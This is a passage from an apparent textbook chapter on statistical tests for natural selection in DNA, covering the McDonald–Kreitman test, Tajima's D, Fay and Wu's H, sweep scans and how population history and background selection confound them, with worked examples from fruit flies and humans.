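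The earlier HKA test, which Richard Hudson, Martin Kreitman and Montserrat Aguadé published in 1987, compares whole regions of the genome. Under neutrality, a region with a high mutation rate should have both more divergence and more polymorphism. The test adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the variance of the count, and compares the total with a chi-square distribution. If two regions each have 40 differences between species, but one has 20 polymorphisms and the other only 4, a beneficial mutation may recently have spread through the second region and carried nearby variants with it. Unusually high polymorphism can instead indicate balancing selection, which keeps several variants in a population. However, separate regions have separate family trees, and chance alone makes some trees longer than others. The McDonald–Kreitman test largely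 avoids this problem because its two kinds of site lie side by side in the same gene.

### The *Adh* gene in fruit flies

McDonald and Kreitman (1991), in *Adaptive protein evolution at the Adh locus in Drosophila*, introduced the test with the gene for alcohol dehydrogenase, an enzyme that breaks down alcohol. They compared its sequence within and between three species of fruit fly. Booker, Jackson and Keightley (2017), in *Detecting positive selection in the genome*, reproduce the counts:

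| | Fixed differences | Polymorphisms |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsynonymous | 7 | 2 |
| Synonymous | 17 | 42 |

There are 2 nonsynonymous and 42 synonymous polymorphisms. At the same ratio, we would expect 17 × 2/42, or about 0.8, nonsynonymous differences between the species alongside the 17 synonymous ones, but there are 7. The neutrality index is (2/42)/(7/17), or about 0.12, and α is about 0.88.

Fisher's exact test keeps the row and column totals constant and calculates the probability that chance would distribute the 9 nonsynonymous changes at least this unevenly between the two columns. That probability is about 0.007, low enough to reject the null at the usual 5% level. McDonald and Kreitman concluded that positive selection had fixed the excess nonsynonymous changes.

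The estimate of α is much less certain than the rejection, because it depends heavily on the two nonsynonymous polymorphisms. The usual approximation for a table of four counts gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.98. Many genes have too few polymorphisms for any conclusion. *Molecular population genetics of the Polycomb genes in Drosophila subobscura* reports a significant result for only one of the genes it tested, with an NI of 0.29. Another gene had a strong mismatch between polymorphism and divergence but too few variable sites for the test to detect it.

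### Slightly harmful mutations and past population size

The derivation assumed that every nonsynonymous mutation is either neutral or strongly harmful. Slightly harmful mutations can drift to noticeable frequencies within a species but seldom reach fixation, so they add more to Pn than to Dn and make the estimate of α too low.

In a population of 10,000, mutations with a disadvantage of one part in ten thousand reach fixation at about 7% of the neutral rate, by Kimura's formula. They contribute 46% as much as neutral mutations to the differences between two randomly chosen copies of a gene. If 20% of nonsynonymous mutations are neutral, 20% have this slight disadvantage, and selection removes the other 60% at once, the per-site ratio of nonsynonymous to synonymous change is 0.293 within the species and 0.215 between species. The test then gives an α of −0.36, even though there is no positive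 selection. If positive selection had fixed 40% of the nonsynonymous substitutions, the test would give 0.18 instead of the correct 0.40.

A true share can't be negative, so a clearly negative α is a sign that an assumption has failed. If α is too low but still positive, its value alone doesn't reveal the error.

Population growth can bias the estimate upward instead. If the population in the example had only 100 members for nearly all the time since the species split, the slightly harmful mutations would have become fixed at 98% of the neutral rate, and the ratio between species would be 0.396. If the population later grew to 10,000 and its polymorphism had time to adjust, the ratio within it would still be 0.293. The test would then give an α of 0.26, even though no substitution was beneficial.

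A recent fall in population size has the opposite effect, because harmful variants become more common in the surviving population. Booker and colleagues describe a comparison of the house mouse and the brown rat in which α was 0.32 with polymorphism data from mice and −0.29 with data from rats, although both calculations used the same divergence. They attribute the negative value to a past crash in the rat population. Sudden changes in population size affect other tests too, and a later chapter covers the models that allow for them.

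Selection on synonymous sites is another source of error. Sella, Petrov and colleagues (2009) point out in *Pervasive Natural Selection in the Drosophila Genome?* that weak purifying selection at these sites inflates α because it reduces synonymous divergence more than synonymous polymorphism.

### Correcting for slightly harmful mutations

The simplest correction is to ignore rare variants, since selection usually keeps harmful ones at low frequencies. Researchers often drop variants carried by fewer than 5% or 15% of the sampled gene copies. This assumes that harmful variants never exceed the cut-off. Murga-Moreno, Coronado-Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *impMKT*, also calculate that a 15% cut-off can remove up to 80% of the variants in a typical fruit-fly gene and 90% in a typical human one.

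Their imputed test is meant to remove only the harmful variants. They illustrate it with a hypothetical gene that has 15 nonsynonymous and 8 synonymous fixed differences. The gene also has 11 nonsynonymous polymorphisms, 7 of them below the cut-off, and 17 synonymous ones, 6 of them below. That leaves 4 nonsynonymous and 11 synonymous polymorphisms above the cut-off. If neutral variants below the cut-off have the same ratio, there should be 6 × 4/11, or about 2, neutral nonsynonymous variants alongside the 6 synonymous ones. The test subtracts the other 5 nonsynonymous variants, which are presumably harmful.

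| Version | Polymorphisms kept (nonsynonymous, synonymous) | α | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11, 17 | 0.65 | 0.093 |
| 15% cut-off | 4, 11 | 0.81 | 0.045 |
| Imputed | 6, 17 | 0.81 | 0.017 |

The last two values of α agree because the imputed estimate extends the ratio above the cut-off to the rest of the data, so apart from rounding it always equals the estimate from the cut-off. The P values differ, however. With a 25% cut-off, the imputed test found 2,242 fruit-fly genes under positive selection, compared with 929 for simple removal and 1,493 for the original test. The imputed test's P value is probably too small, because Fisher's test treats the imputed count as an observation, although it is an estimate from a few common variants.

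The asymptotic test does not rely on a single cut-off. As Haller and Messer (2017), in *asymptoticMK*, explain, it calculates α separately from variants at each frequency x:

α(x) = 1 − (Ds × Pn(x))/(Dn × Ps(x))

Harmful variants become scarcer as x rises, so α(x) climbs and levels off. The program fits a curve, usually a + b × e^(−cx), and takes its value at x = 1, the frequency of a mutation that has reached fixation. Past changes in population size distort the frequencies of both kinds of variant, but the distortion cancels in the ratio if it affects both equally. Researchers using the method must determine which variant is new, which they infer from a related species, called an outgroup. Mistakes in this step are most serious at very low and very high frequencies, so the program by default ignores frequencies below 10% and above 90%.

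Haller and Messer tested the asymptotic method on simulated populations. In their baseline case, the true α was 0.33, and the asymptotic method gave 0.31 on average, while the original formula gave 0.16. With a tenth as many mutations, the asymptotic average was still close to the true value, but individual estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Murga-Moreno and colleagues found that the method needed pools of at least 500 fruit-fly genes, or more than 1,000 human ones, to produce an estimate every time, so it is unsuitable for a single gene such as *Adh*.

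All these versions assume that beneficial variants are too short-lived to appear as polymorphisms. Weakly beneficial variants spread slowly, so they may appear in a sample, often at high frequencies, and lower the end of the curve. Murga-Moreno, Casillas and colleagues (2024), in *An efficient and robust ABC approach to infer the rate and strength*, simulated a case where most adaptation came from such mutations. The true α was 0.37, and the asymptotic test gave 0.20. When they deleted the beneficial variants from the simulated data, the test gave 0.35.

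Their alternative infers α by simulation. The program draws 100,000 sets of values for α, the strength of selection and other quantities, and simulates the α(x) curve each set would produce. It then keeps the 2.5% of sets whose curves most resemble the observed one, and the spread of α among them indicates the uncertainty. The model includes weakly and strongly beneficial mutations and the effect of harmful mutations on nearby variants, but its estimates depend on assumptions about how fitness effects are distributed. The program draws α only from values between 0 and 0.9, so it can't return a negative estimate, which in the simpler versions would reveal a problem.

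### Estimates for fruit flies and humans

Smith and Eyre-Walker made an early estimate for fruit flies in *Adaptive protein evolution in Drosophila*, attributing 45% of amino-acid substitutions to positive selection. Later corrections mostly raised the figure. For humans, the estimate can be positive or negative depending on the method.

*MKado* (Rivera-Colón, Rehmann and Kern, 2026) shows this with 12,437 human genes. MKado is a free Python program that accepts either aligned gene sequences or files of genetic variants. It runs the original, cut-off, imputed and asymptotic tests, and a version that uses a second outgroup to work out which lineage each substitution occurred on. It can process thousands of genes at once and adjusts for the number of tests. Earlier programs each covered only part of this. One runs only on Windows, and the asymptotic web tool does not accept raw sequences. By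 default, MKado keeps all variants, however rare, so users who want a cut-off must set it themselves.

The table compares its results with those of Murga-Moreno and colleagues (2022). The first set uses variation in 178 Yoruba people, with the orangutan as outgroup. Murga-Moreno and colleagues pooled 1,000 genes at a time from Zambian flies and from African people. Their last method, the program Grapes, estimates the distribution of harmful effects from variant frequencies, then predicts how many substitutions would have occurred without positive selection.

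| Method | Fruit flies | Humans, chimpanzee outgroup | Humans, orangutan outgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variants | – | – | −0.85 |
| 15% cut-off | – | – | −0.09 |
| Imputed | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Asymptotic | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Grapes | 0.77 | 0.27 | – |

The first human figures are low because human populations carry many slightly harmful variants. The asymptotic estimate is 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.25. When Rivera-Colón and colleagues used the chimpanzee as outgroup, the estimate was 0.08, and the interval was much wider, from −1.22 to 0.11, because there were far fewer differences to count. With this outgroup, no single gene was significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

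In fruit flies, a high α is hard to attribute to population history. Sella and colleagues note that estimates are consistently high in fly species with different histories. They also cite evidence that does not depend on this test. Beneficial mutations reduce nearby variation as they spread, and fly genomes have less variation where proteins have changed more. But one study that used the McDonald–Kreitman estimate of α arrived at an adaptive substitution about every 200 generations, while another that used dips in variation arrived at one every 3,000. Sella and colleagues suggest that about 95% of adaptive substitutions involve selection too weak to leave a visible dip, which would reconcile the two estimates.

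Flies could have a higher α than humans without adapting faster, because the denominator of α includes slightly harmful substitutions, which are more common in small populations. Suppose two species both have 0.1 adaptive nonsynonymous substitutions for each synonymous one, per site. If the rate for all other nonsynonymous substitutions is 0.05 in one species and 0.2 in the other, α is 0.67 in the first and 0.33 in the second. Booker and colleagues recommend comparing the adaptive rate itself, called ωa. They describe Nicolas Galtier's study of 44 pairs of animal species, in which α rose with effective population size but ωa showed no significant relationship with it.

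### Whether the excess is adaptation

The test treats substitutions as independent of one another. Borne, Taverner and Andolfatto (2026), in *Epistasis among clustered lineage-specific amino acid substitutions in the Drosophila Trio protein*, examined a case where this is false. In one fruit-fly lineage, three amino acids changed within a short stretch of an otherwise highly conserved part of Trio, a protein involved in nerve cell growth. A site-by-site extension of the McDonald–Kreitman approach had classified all three changes as adaptive, though the ordinary test on the whole protein did not reject neutrality.

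The researchers edited flies to carry each of the eight possible combinations of old and new amino acids. Flies with the ancestral version survived, moved and reproduced as well as flies with the modern one. All six intermediate versions were harmful in flies with two copies. Three were lethal, one let only a few flies reach adulthood, none of which produced offspring, and two impaired movement. Flies with one intermediate copy and one ancestral copy seemed healthy. The three mutations could therefore have persisted at low frequencies until they came together on one chromosome, and then reached fixation together.

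Such a group adds three substitutions to Dn, while selection against the intermediates keeps Pn low. The test would show an excess even if the final combination were no better than the original. Borne and colleagues think a neutral outcome is unlikely for Trio but can't exclude it. Their experiments could not detect a fitness difference smaller than about 30%, and even a 1% advantage would be large in nature. They also tested the mutations in modern flies, and the intermediates may have been less harmful in the ancestral genome. They conclude that if interactions like this are common, the usual estimates for fruit flies, which they put at 50–90%, may be too high, though nobody has worked out by how much.

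Another objection accepts that positive selection occurred but questions whether it produced adaptation. A slightly harmful mutation can become fixed by drift, and a later mutation that reverses it will be beneficial. Latrille, Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the proportion of beneficial mutations that are not adaptive in mammals*, tried to measure how common such repairs are. They used the genes of 87 mammal species to estimate which amino acids work best at each position, assuming that this has stayed the same across mammals. They classed a mutation as a repair if it moved towards a better amino acid, and checked the prediction against variation in 28 populations of six other groups, including humans, cattle and sheep.

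Repairs made up only about 1% of possible nonsynonymous mutations but 10–13% of the nonsynonymous substitutions in these lineages. They reached fixation 1.17 to 1.75 times as often as synonymous mutations, as expected if they were weakly beneficial. In 24 of the 28 populations, they accounted for 15–45% of all beneficial mutations. The exact share is uncertain, because the average fell from 30% to 14% when Latrille and colleagues excluded changes at CpG sites, where C is followed by G and mutations are unusually frequent. Repeated adaptation in the same direction in several species could also look like repair. The team considers this a minor factor, since the share rose when they removed genes known for frequent adaptation.

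These percentages refer to beneficial mutations, so one can't subtract them from α, which is a share of substitutions. If α is 0.5, positive selection may well have fixed half of the substitutions, but some of those may only have restored fitness lost to drift.

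## Tajima's D and other statistics on variant frequencies

The McDonald–Kreitman test needs a second species, and its original version counts every variant equally, however common it is in the sample. Selection also changes how common variants are, so biologists can look for it within a single species. They start from the site-frequency spectrum, which counts the variable sites at which the new variant appears once, twice, three times and so on in a sample of gene copies.

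### The spectrum without selection

In a population of constant size with no selection, the expected number of sites where the new variant appears i times is θ/i. Here θ is 4Nμ, where μ is the mutation rate of the whole stretch of DNA, not of one site. Variants that appear once should therefore be twice as common as those that appear twice, and five times as common as those that appear five times.

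This follows from the family tree of the sampled copies. Coalescent theory describes how their lines of descent, traced back in time, merge in common ancestors. Any two lines have a probability of 1/(2N) of merging in a given generation. Ten copies form 45 pairs, so the most recent merger is on average about 2N/45 generations back. Once only two lines remain, they take another 2N generations on average to merge.

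A mutation on a branch of this tree appears in every sampled copy that descends from the branch. Each of the ten copies has its own outermost branch, and a mutation there appears only once in the sample. Branches with five descendants exist only further back, after several mergers, and there are at most two at any time. On average, the branches with i descendants have a total length of 4N/i generations. Multiplying by μ gives θ/i, the expected number of mutations that appear in i copies, provided that no site mutates twice.

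### Tajima's D

There is more than one way to estimate θ from the spectrum. The number of variable sites, S, has an expected value of θ × a1, where a1 = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1) for a sample of n copies. Dividing S by a1 gives Watterson's estimator of θ. Another estimator is π, the average number of differences between two copies in the sample. The branches connecting two copies total 4N generations on average, 2N on each side, so the expected value of π is also θ.

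The two estimators weight variants differently. Every variable site adds 1/a1 to Watterson's estimator, however common the variant is. A site where the variant appears i times adds 2i(n − i)/(n(n − 1)) to π, which is most when half the copies carry it. An excess of rare variants therefore pulls π below Watterson's estimator. Tajima's D is the difference between them divided by an estimate of its standard deviation:

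D = (π − S/a1) / √(e1S + e2S(S − 1))

The constants e1 and e2 depend only on n. With a2 = 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/(n − 1)², they are

e1 = [(n + 1)/(3(n − 1)) − 1/a1] / a1

e2 = [2(n² + n + 3)/(9n(n − 1)) − (n + 2)/(a1n) + a2/a1²] / (a1² + a2)

Suppose a biologist sequences ten copies of a gene and finds 16 variable sites. The new variant appears in one copy at 11 of the sites, in two copies at three sites, and in five copies at two sites.

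| Times the variant appears | Expected sites | Observed sites | Added to π by each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 11 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 6 to 9 | 3.1 | 0 | 0.53 to 0.20 |

For ten copies, a1 is 2.829, e1 is 0.0191 and e2 is 0.00495. Watterson's estimator is 16/2.829, or 5.66, and π is 11 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.36 + 2 × 0.56, or 4.38 with unrounded coefficients. π minus Watterson's estimator is −1.28, and the standard deviation of this difference is about 1.22, so D is −1.05.

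The negative sign reflects the excess of variants that appear only once. If the 16 sites were independent, the probability of 11 or more such variants would be about 0.007, and the biologist would reject neutrality. But without recombination, all the sites share one family tree. If the outermost branches of that tree happen to be long, many sites will have rare variants even without selection. D allows for this, and −1.05 is well inside the range from −2 to 2 that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Calculating Tajima's D* (2005) gives as a rough guide to unremarkable values. The sample also gives the test little power, since D would have been only −2.01 even if all 16 variants had appeared just once.

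*Interpreting Tajima's D*, part of the documentation for the program pixy, explains why the rough guide can mislead. Recombination gives different parts of a chromosome different family trees, and their chance deviations partly average out. In pixy's simulations of windows of 10,000 DNA letters, the standard deviation of D under neutrality was about 0.87 without recombination and 0.19 with a realistic amount. A D of −1.05 would therefore be ordinary without recombination but extreme with it. The average D was also slightly below zero. To find how probable a value of D is under neutrality, a researcher has to simulate neutral data that match the real data in recombination, diversity and missing values. Without such simulations, the documentation recommends using D only to compare windows or populations processed in the same way. Every genome has a lowest 1% of windows whether or not selection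 has acted, so picking out the windows with the lowest values, as many studies do, does not by itself show selection.

MIT OpenCourseWare also gives a real example from a 630-site stretch of human mitochondrial DNA. In 77 people from Asia, 103 sites varied, π was 8.4 and Watterson's estimator was 21.0, so D was −2.02. In 72 people from Africa, D was −0.53. The Asian value suggests a departure from the null, but population growth or recovery from a bottleneck could have caused it as easily as selection.

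### How selection changes the spectrum

A selective sweep occurs when a beneficial mutation spreads through a population and carries the neighbouring DNA with it. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage takes roughly 2,000 generations to reach fixation, compared with about 40,000 for a neutral mutation that reaches fixation. After the sweep, all copies of the DNA close to the selected site descend from one recent ancestor. Their family tree looks like a star, with long separate branches that meet near the time of the sweep. Variation is low at first, and each new mutation appears in only one copy, so D becomes negative.

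Fruit flies have less genetic variation in regions of the genome where recombination is low, as expected if sweeps there carry longer stretches of DNA with them. A lower mutation rate in these regions would reduce differences between species as well as variation within them, but Casillas and Barbadilla report in *Molecular Population Genetics* (2017) that differences between species do not depend on the local recombination rate.

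This description applies to a hard sweep, which starts from a single copy of the beneficial mutation. In a soft sweep the same mutation arises several times, and more than one ancestral line survives. According to *Soft Sweeps III*, the average D after a soft sweep is close to zero, although individual values vary much more than under neutrality. A D near zero is therefore weak evidence against a sweep.

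Balancing selection has the opposite effect on D from a hard sweep. It can keep two versions of a gene in a population for a very long time, so the gene's family tree has two old groups joined by long inner branches. Mutations on those branches appear in many of the sampled sequences, which makes D positive.

Purifying selection keeps harmful variants rare. In the earlier population of 10,000, mutations with a disadvantage of 0.01% would be found in just one of ten sampled copies 78% as often as neutral mutations, but in five of the ten only 29% as often. This makes D negative even without a sweep. Selection against harmful mutations also affects nearby neutral variants. Kreitman notes in *Methods to detect selection in populations with applications to the human* that a departure from neutrality may be due to selection at a closely linked site, so the gene with the unusual D may not be the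 one under selection.

### Fay and Wu's H

An excess of rare variants has many possible causes, but sweeps also leave a more specific sign. Recombination during a sweep can separate the beneficial mutation from some of its neighbours. A neighbouring variant that was rare beforehand may then end up in most copies but not all. Such variants are scarce under neutrality. In the worked example, the expected number of sites with a new variant in nine of the ten copies is only 0.6.

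Fay and Wu's H compares π with another estimator, θH, to which each site adds 2i²/(n(n − 1)). A variant in nine of ten copies adds 1.8 to θH but only 0.2 to π. Both estimators have an expected value of θ under neutrality, so H = π − θH should be near zero under neutrality and negative after a sweep. In the worked example, θH is 1.62 and H is 2.76, so there is no sign of a sweep. If the two variants in five copies had been in nine, H would have been −0.44.

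In West Africa, selection has fixed a malaria-resistant version of the Duffy gene. Tajima's D is not negative there, but H is significant, according to CSHL Press' *Measuring Distortions in the Pattern of Neutral Variation*. Unlike D, H requires an outgroup to determine which variant is new. If a biologist gets this wrong for a variant in one of ten copies, it will appear in nine and H will fall by 1.78, so a few such mistakes could look like a sweep.

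D and H belong to a large family of tests that compare two weighted estimates of θ. *A General Framework for Neutrality Tests Based on the Site Frequency Spectrum* (Ramos-Onsins, Marmorini and colleagues, 2023) shows that no single test of this kind can detect every departure from neutrality, so a researcher has to choose the weights with a particular alternative in mind. Poorly chosen weights can reverse the result. In one older test, variants with frequencies of 30–40% have a positive average weight in a sample of 10 and a negative one in a sample of 100.

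### Scanning genomes for sweeps

*Power of neutrality tests for detecting natural selection* (Tanaka, Hayakawa and Teshima, 2023) measured how well D, H and two other tests detect simulated sweeps. The other two use long stretches of identical DNA around a variant, which are a sign that it spread before recombination could break them up. These two tests usually had more power than D and H while the beneficial variant was still spreading, but they stop working once it reaches fixation. H worked best close to fixation and for a short time afterwards. D could detect older sweeps, and its power peaked for mutations that arose about 0.2N generations ago, which is 20,000 years with the simulated population of 5,000 and generations of 20 years.

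None of the four tests worked well when N × s was below 10. In the first chapter, a beneficial mutation with an N × s of 10 reached fixation 40 times as often as a neutral one, so selection can strongly affect which mutations become fixed and still be too weak for these tests to detect reliably.

Composite-likelihood scans such as SweepFinder2 use the whole frequency spectrum and the position of each variant. At each point along the chromosome, they calculate how probable the nearby variant frequencies would be if a sweep had occurred there, assuming that its effect weakens with distance. They compare this with the probability of the same frequencies under a background spectrum. The scans multiply the probabilities for separate sites as if the sites were independent. They are not, so researchers have to set the significance threshold by simulation.

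The result then depends on the simulated null. Soni and Jensen (2025), in *Inferring demographic and selective histories from population genomic data*, built one for humans by fitting a population history with 25 parameters to 146 regions far from any known functional DNA, then adding harmful mutations to match the variation in 397 coding regions. They simulated this model without sweeps to get the background spectrum for SweepFinder2. They also added artificial sweeps to the simulations and counted how many the program found.

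A power check like this can change the interpretation of a scan. An earlier version of the program found a significant signal in mice from the Nebraska Sand Hills but none in beach mice from Florida. *On the Prospect of Identifying Adaptive Loci in Recently Bottlenecked Populations* reports simulations of both populations. In the small Florida population, the program had very little power to detect even recent sweeps, so the absence of a signal there is little evidence against a sweep. It had more power in the larger Nebraska population, but also produced more false positives.

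### Inferred genealogies and machine learning

Frequencies only summarize the family tree, so some newer methods try to reconstruct the tree itself. *An approximate full-likelihood method for inferring selection and allele frequency trajectories* (Stern, Wilton and Nielsen, 2019) introduced one called CLUES. It uses another program to sample many plausible family trees for a stretch of DNA, assuming neutrality. If a variant spread quickly, few copies carried it until recently, so the lines of descent that carry it merge within a short time, going back in time. CLUES calculates how probable each tree would be for different values of s, relative to s = 0, and averages these ratios over the trees.

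Stern and colleagues tested CLUES on simulated samples of 25 people from a constant population of 10,000. For a variant at a frequency of 75% with an advantage of 0.3%, CLUES had about 90% power at the 1% significance level. The next best method, which measures shared stretches of DNA, had about 20%, and Tajima's D had less than 5%. With an advantage of 0.1%, or an N × s of 10, CLUES still had about 45% power and the others had less than 5%. All the methods did worse in simulations of European population history. These comparisons favour CLUES somewhat, because the tree-building program received the same population size used to generate the data. Even so, the program inferred nearly seven times the true number of mergers in the last 100 generations of the constant population, which biased the estimates of past frequencies for less common variants.

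The team applied CLUES to 11 human variants associated with pigmentation and found strong selection on several of them within the last 5,000 years. Contrary to earlier claims, they found no evidence of selection on the gene *TYRP1*.

In machine-learning methods, researchers simulate many stretches of DNA with and without sweeps, then train a classifier to distinguish the two using many statistics at once. The classifier can learn combinations of statistics that no one would have thought to write as a formula. Some classifiers also tolerate errors in the assumed population history better than older tests do. However, Stern and colleagues point out that the training simulations may not match the real population. The neutral simulations act as the null model, so if they lack a feature of the real data, the classifier can mistake that feature for selection.

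### How far back each test reaches

Variant frequencies reflect a limited period, because old variants eventually disappear or become fixed. Without selection, the family tree of a large sample goes back about 4N generations on average, where N is the effective population size. For humans, N is about 10,000, which gives 40,000 generations. Soni and Jensen put the split between humans and chimpanzees at about 446,000 generations ago. A sweep during the first nine-tenths of the time since then would usually have left no trace in today's frequencies. Balancing selection can remain visible for longer because it preserves old variants.

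| Test | Period covered | Selection it detects best |
|---|---|---|
| Tajima's D, H and sweep scans | Recent generations, usually far fewer than 4N for sweeps | A single strong sweep |
| McDonald–Kreitman | Since the species split | Several beneficial substitutions in a gene, or an excess across many genes |
| dN/dS | All branches of a tree of species, often many millions of years | Repeated protein changes in the same gene or codons |

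The tests can therefore disagree about a gene without any of them being wrong. A strong sweep 1,000 generations ago could make D clearly negative, but it would add only one substitution to the differences between species, too few to change α or ω noticeably. If a gene had accumulated 20 beneficial substitutions since the species split, but none in the last 4N generations, the McDonald–Kreitman test could detect them while D stayed near zero.

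## When the neutral model is wrong

Rejecting a null model shows only that at least one of its assumptions is probably false. The usual null model for Tajima's D assumes constant population size, random mating, no selection on the tested region or its neighbours, and no more than one mutation at any site. Some of these assumptions fail in almost every natural population, whether or not selection has acted on the tested region. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve this, because the correction assumes that the P values are accurate, which they are only if the null model is correct.

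### Growth and bottlenecks

In a population that has grown, lines of descent seldom merge in the large recent population but merge quickly in the small older one. The family tree therefore has long outer branches, and mutations on them appear as many rare variants, as after a sweep. Suppose a population grew from 1,000 to 10,000 about 2,000 generations ago. For a sample of ten copies, coalescent theory gives an average π of about 80% of Watterson's estimator. With the 16 variable sites in the previous chapter's example, D would be about −0.9 without any selection.

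A fall in population size has the opposite effect at first, because drift removes rare variants before common ones. If the population had shrunk from 10,000 to 1,000 a thousand generations ago, π would be about 12% above Watterson's estimator and D would be about 0.5. Balancing selection also tends to make D positive.

A bottleneck, in which a population shrinks and then recovers, can imitate both a selective sweep and balancing selection in the same genome. Suppose a population spent 1,000 generations at a size of 500 and recovered shortly before the present. If we trace ten copies of a stretch of DNA back in time, there is about a 23% chance that all their lines of descent merge within the bottleneck. When they do, the stretch has a shallow family tree and little variation, as after a sweep. In the other 77% or so of stretches, at least two lines continue into the older, larger population,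 and the tree has long inner branches, as under balancing selection.

In *Population History and Natural Selection Shape Patterns of Genetic Variation*, Akey, Eberle and colleagues (2004) measured how much this matters for real genes. They sequenced 132 genes, most with roles in inflammation, blood clotting or blood pressure, in 24 African-Americans and 23 European-Americans, and applied D, H and two relatives of D. They also simulated four kinds of population history, choosing the parameters for each that best reproduced the average values of D and its relatives across all the genes. These averages should mostly reflect population history, because it affects the whole genome while selection affects only particular genes. The best match for the European-American sample was a bottleneck about 40,000 years ago.

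| Null model | Significant genes, European-American | Significant genes, African-American |
|---|---|---|
| Constant size, no recombination, no correction for multiple tests | 28 | 10 |
| Constant size, with recombination and correction | 22 | 0 |
| Fitted bottleneck, with recombination and correction | 10 | – |
| Significant under constant size and all four fitted histories | 8 | 0 |

If the constant-size null had been right, only about one of the 22 genes should have been a false positive. Population history could account for 14 of them, although some may still have been under selection. The set of significant genes depended heavily on the assumed history, since 40 genes were significant under at least one of the five histories. Four of the eight robust genes are neighbours on chromosome 7, and a single sweep roughly 10,000 years ago could explain all four, so the eight genes may represent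 only five events.

Akey and colleagues fitted the histories to the same genes they then tested. If many of these genes had been under selection, the best-fitting history would have reproduced some of the effects of selection, making selection harder to detect. Fitting the history to DNA outside genes reduces this problem, but selection can affect variation there too.

### Selection at neighbouring sites

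When selection removes a harmful mutation, it also removes the neutral variants on the same piece of chromosome. Geneticists call the resulting loss of neutral variation background selection. They measure it by B, the variation at a neutral site divided by what it would be without selection nearby. Barroso and Ragsdale (2025), in *A model for background selection in non-equilibrium populations*, start from a standard approximation for the effect of one harmful site:

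B = 1 − (u/s) / (1 + r/s)²

Here u is the mutation rate at the harmful site, s is the disadvantage of carrying one copy of the mutation, and r is the probability of recombination between the two sites in one generation. If u is one in 100 million and s is 0.001, a single site removes only 0.001% of the neutral variation beside it. But the values of B for separate sites multiply, so 10,000 such sites close by would remove about 10%. Each site's effect falls to a quarter of its maximum where r equals s, which is 100,000 letters away if the chance of recombination between adjacent letters is one in 100 million.

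Fruit flies have compact genomes and large populations, so the effect should be stronger in them. In *Background Selection as Baseline for Nucleotide Variation across the Drosophila Genome*, Comeron (2014) calculated B for every 1,000 letters of the fruit-fly genome from the positions of genes, a detailed map of recombination and estimates of the harmful mutation rate. The calculation did not use the genetic variation it was meant to predict. The median B was 0.59, so a typical region had lost about 41% of its neutral variation. Even the least affected of 119,027 regions had a B of 0.90, so no part of the genome could serve as a reference class free of selection nearby.

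Comeron then compared these predictions with real diversity in windows of 100,000 letters. Background selection alone explained up to 70% of the variation in diversity along individual chromosome arms. For all the non-sex chromosomes together, the figure was 59%, according to *Background selection as null hypothesis in population genomics*. The exact amount of lost variation is less certain. The median B ranged from about 0.43 to 0.77 under other assumptions about harmful mutations, but the ranking of regions hardly changed.

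Sweeps also reduce variation most where recombination is low, so they may be responsible for some of the 70%. In the earlier population of 10,000, a sweep by a mutation with a 1% advantage would remove roughly 90% of the variation 10,000 letters away and roughly 30% at 100,000 letters. *Background selection as null hypothesis in population genomics* describes how Elyashiv and colleagues fitted both processes to fruit-fly data. Background selection explained diversity better than sweeps did, but a model with both was better still in windows of 100,000 letters or fewer.

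Background selection also leaves an excess of rare variants, which researchers who assume neutrality can mistake for a sign of population growth. Researchers need to estimate B and population history together, because changes in population size alter the effect of background selection on variation. Suppose background selection has reduced variation at one site to 60% of the neutral level, roughly as if the population there were 6,000 instead of 10,000. If the population falls to a tenth of its size, both this site and an unaffected one lose variation, but the affected site loses it faster. After 2,000 generations, the affected site has only about 38% as much variation as the unaffected one, so a researcher who assumed a constant population size would greatly overestimate background selection. In Barroso and Ragsdale's model of a human chromosome, the error from this assumption was largest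 about 5,000 generations after a tenfold fall in population size.

### Biased gene conversion and uneven rates

Recombination can favour a variant that doesn't benefit the organism. When two copies of a chromosome exchange DNA, the cell repairs any mismatches between them, and the repair keeps G or C slightly more often than A or T. Because of this bias, called GC-biased gene conversion, an individual with a G on one copy and an A on the other passes on the G slightly more than half the time. If the probability of passing on the G is (1 + b)/2, the G spreads as if it had a selective advantage of b.

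In a population of 10,000, biased gene conversion matters even when b is 0.000025, which means that an individual with one G and one A at a site passes on the G 50.00125% of the time. By Kimura's formula, mutations from A or T to G or C then reach fixation at 1.58 times the neutral rate, and mutations in the other direction at 0.58 times. A stretch with unusually many substitutions can therefore look like positive selection. If nearly all of them are changes to G or C, biased gene conversion is a likely explanation.

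*Neutral Evolution* estimates that only 5% of the human genome evolves neutrally. The other 95% includes many sites where mutations have no effect on fitness but background selection or biased gene conversion still influences their frequencies.

Mutation and recombination rates also vary along the genome, and where recombination is low, background selection and sweeps affect longer stretches of it. Soni, Pfeifer and Jensen (2023), in *The effects of mutation and recombination rate heterogeneity*, simulated populations based on fruit flies, with constant or varying rates, and analysed the results with standard programs. Without selection, varying rates did little to reduce accuracy. When the simulations included harmful mutations, one program for inferring population size tended to underestimate the present population, and another tended to overestimate it.

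Estimates of the harm done by mutations were even less accurate. Grapes, covered in the McDonald–Kreitman chapter, and a similar program both inferred that mutations were largely neutral, whatever mixture was simulated. This error would make α too low, because the program would overestimate the number of substitutions expected without positive selection. Unmodelled multi-nucleotide mutations and the uneven mutation rates of tumours, both covered in the dN/dS chapter, cause similar problems.

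### Fitting a baseline before testing

One response is to replace the simple neutral null with a baseline model that includes all the processes known to operate throughout the genome. Johri, Pfeifer and Jensen (2023), in *Developing an evolutionary baseline model for humans*, built one for the Yoruba of Ibadan, Nigeria, by estimating population history and the effects of harmful mutations together. The more common approach fits the history first, from supposedly neutral sites, and risks mistaking background selection for population growth. Comparing sites at different distances from a gene helps to separate the two, because background selection weakens with distance while growth affects all sites.

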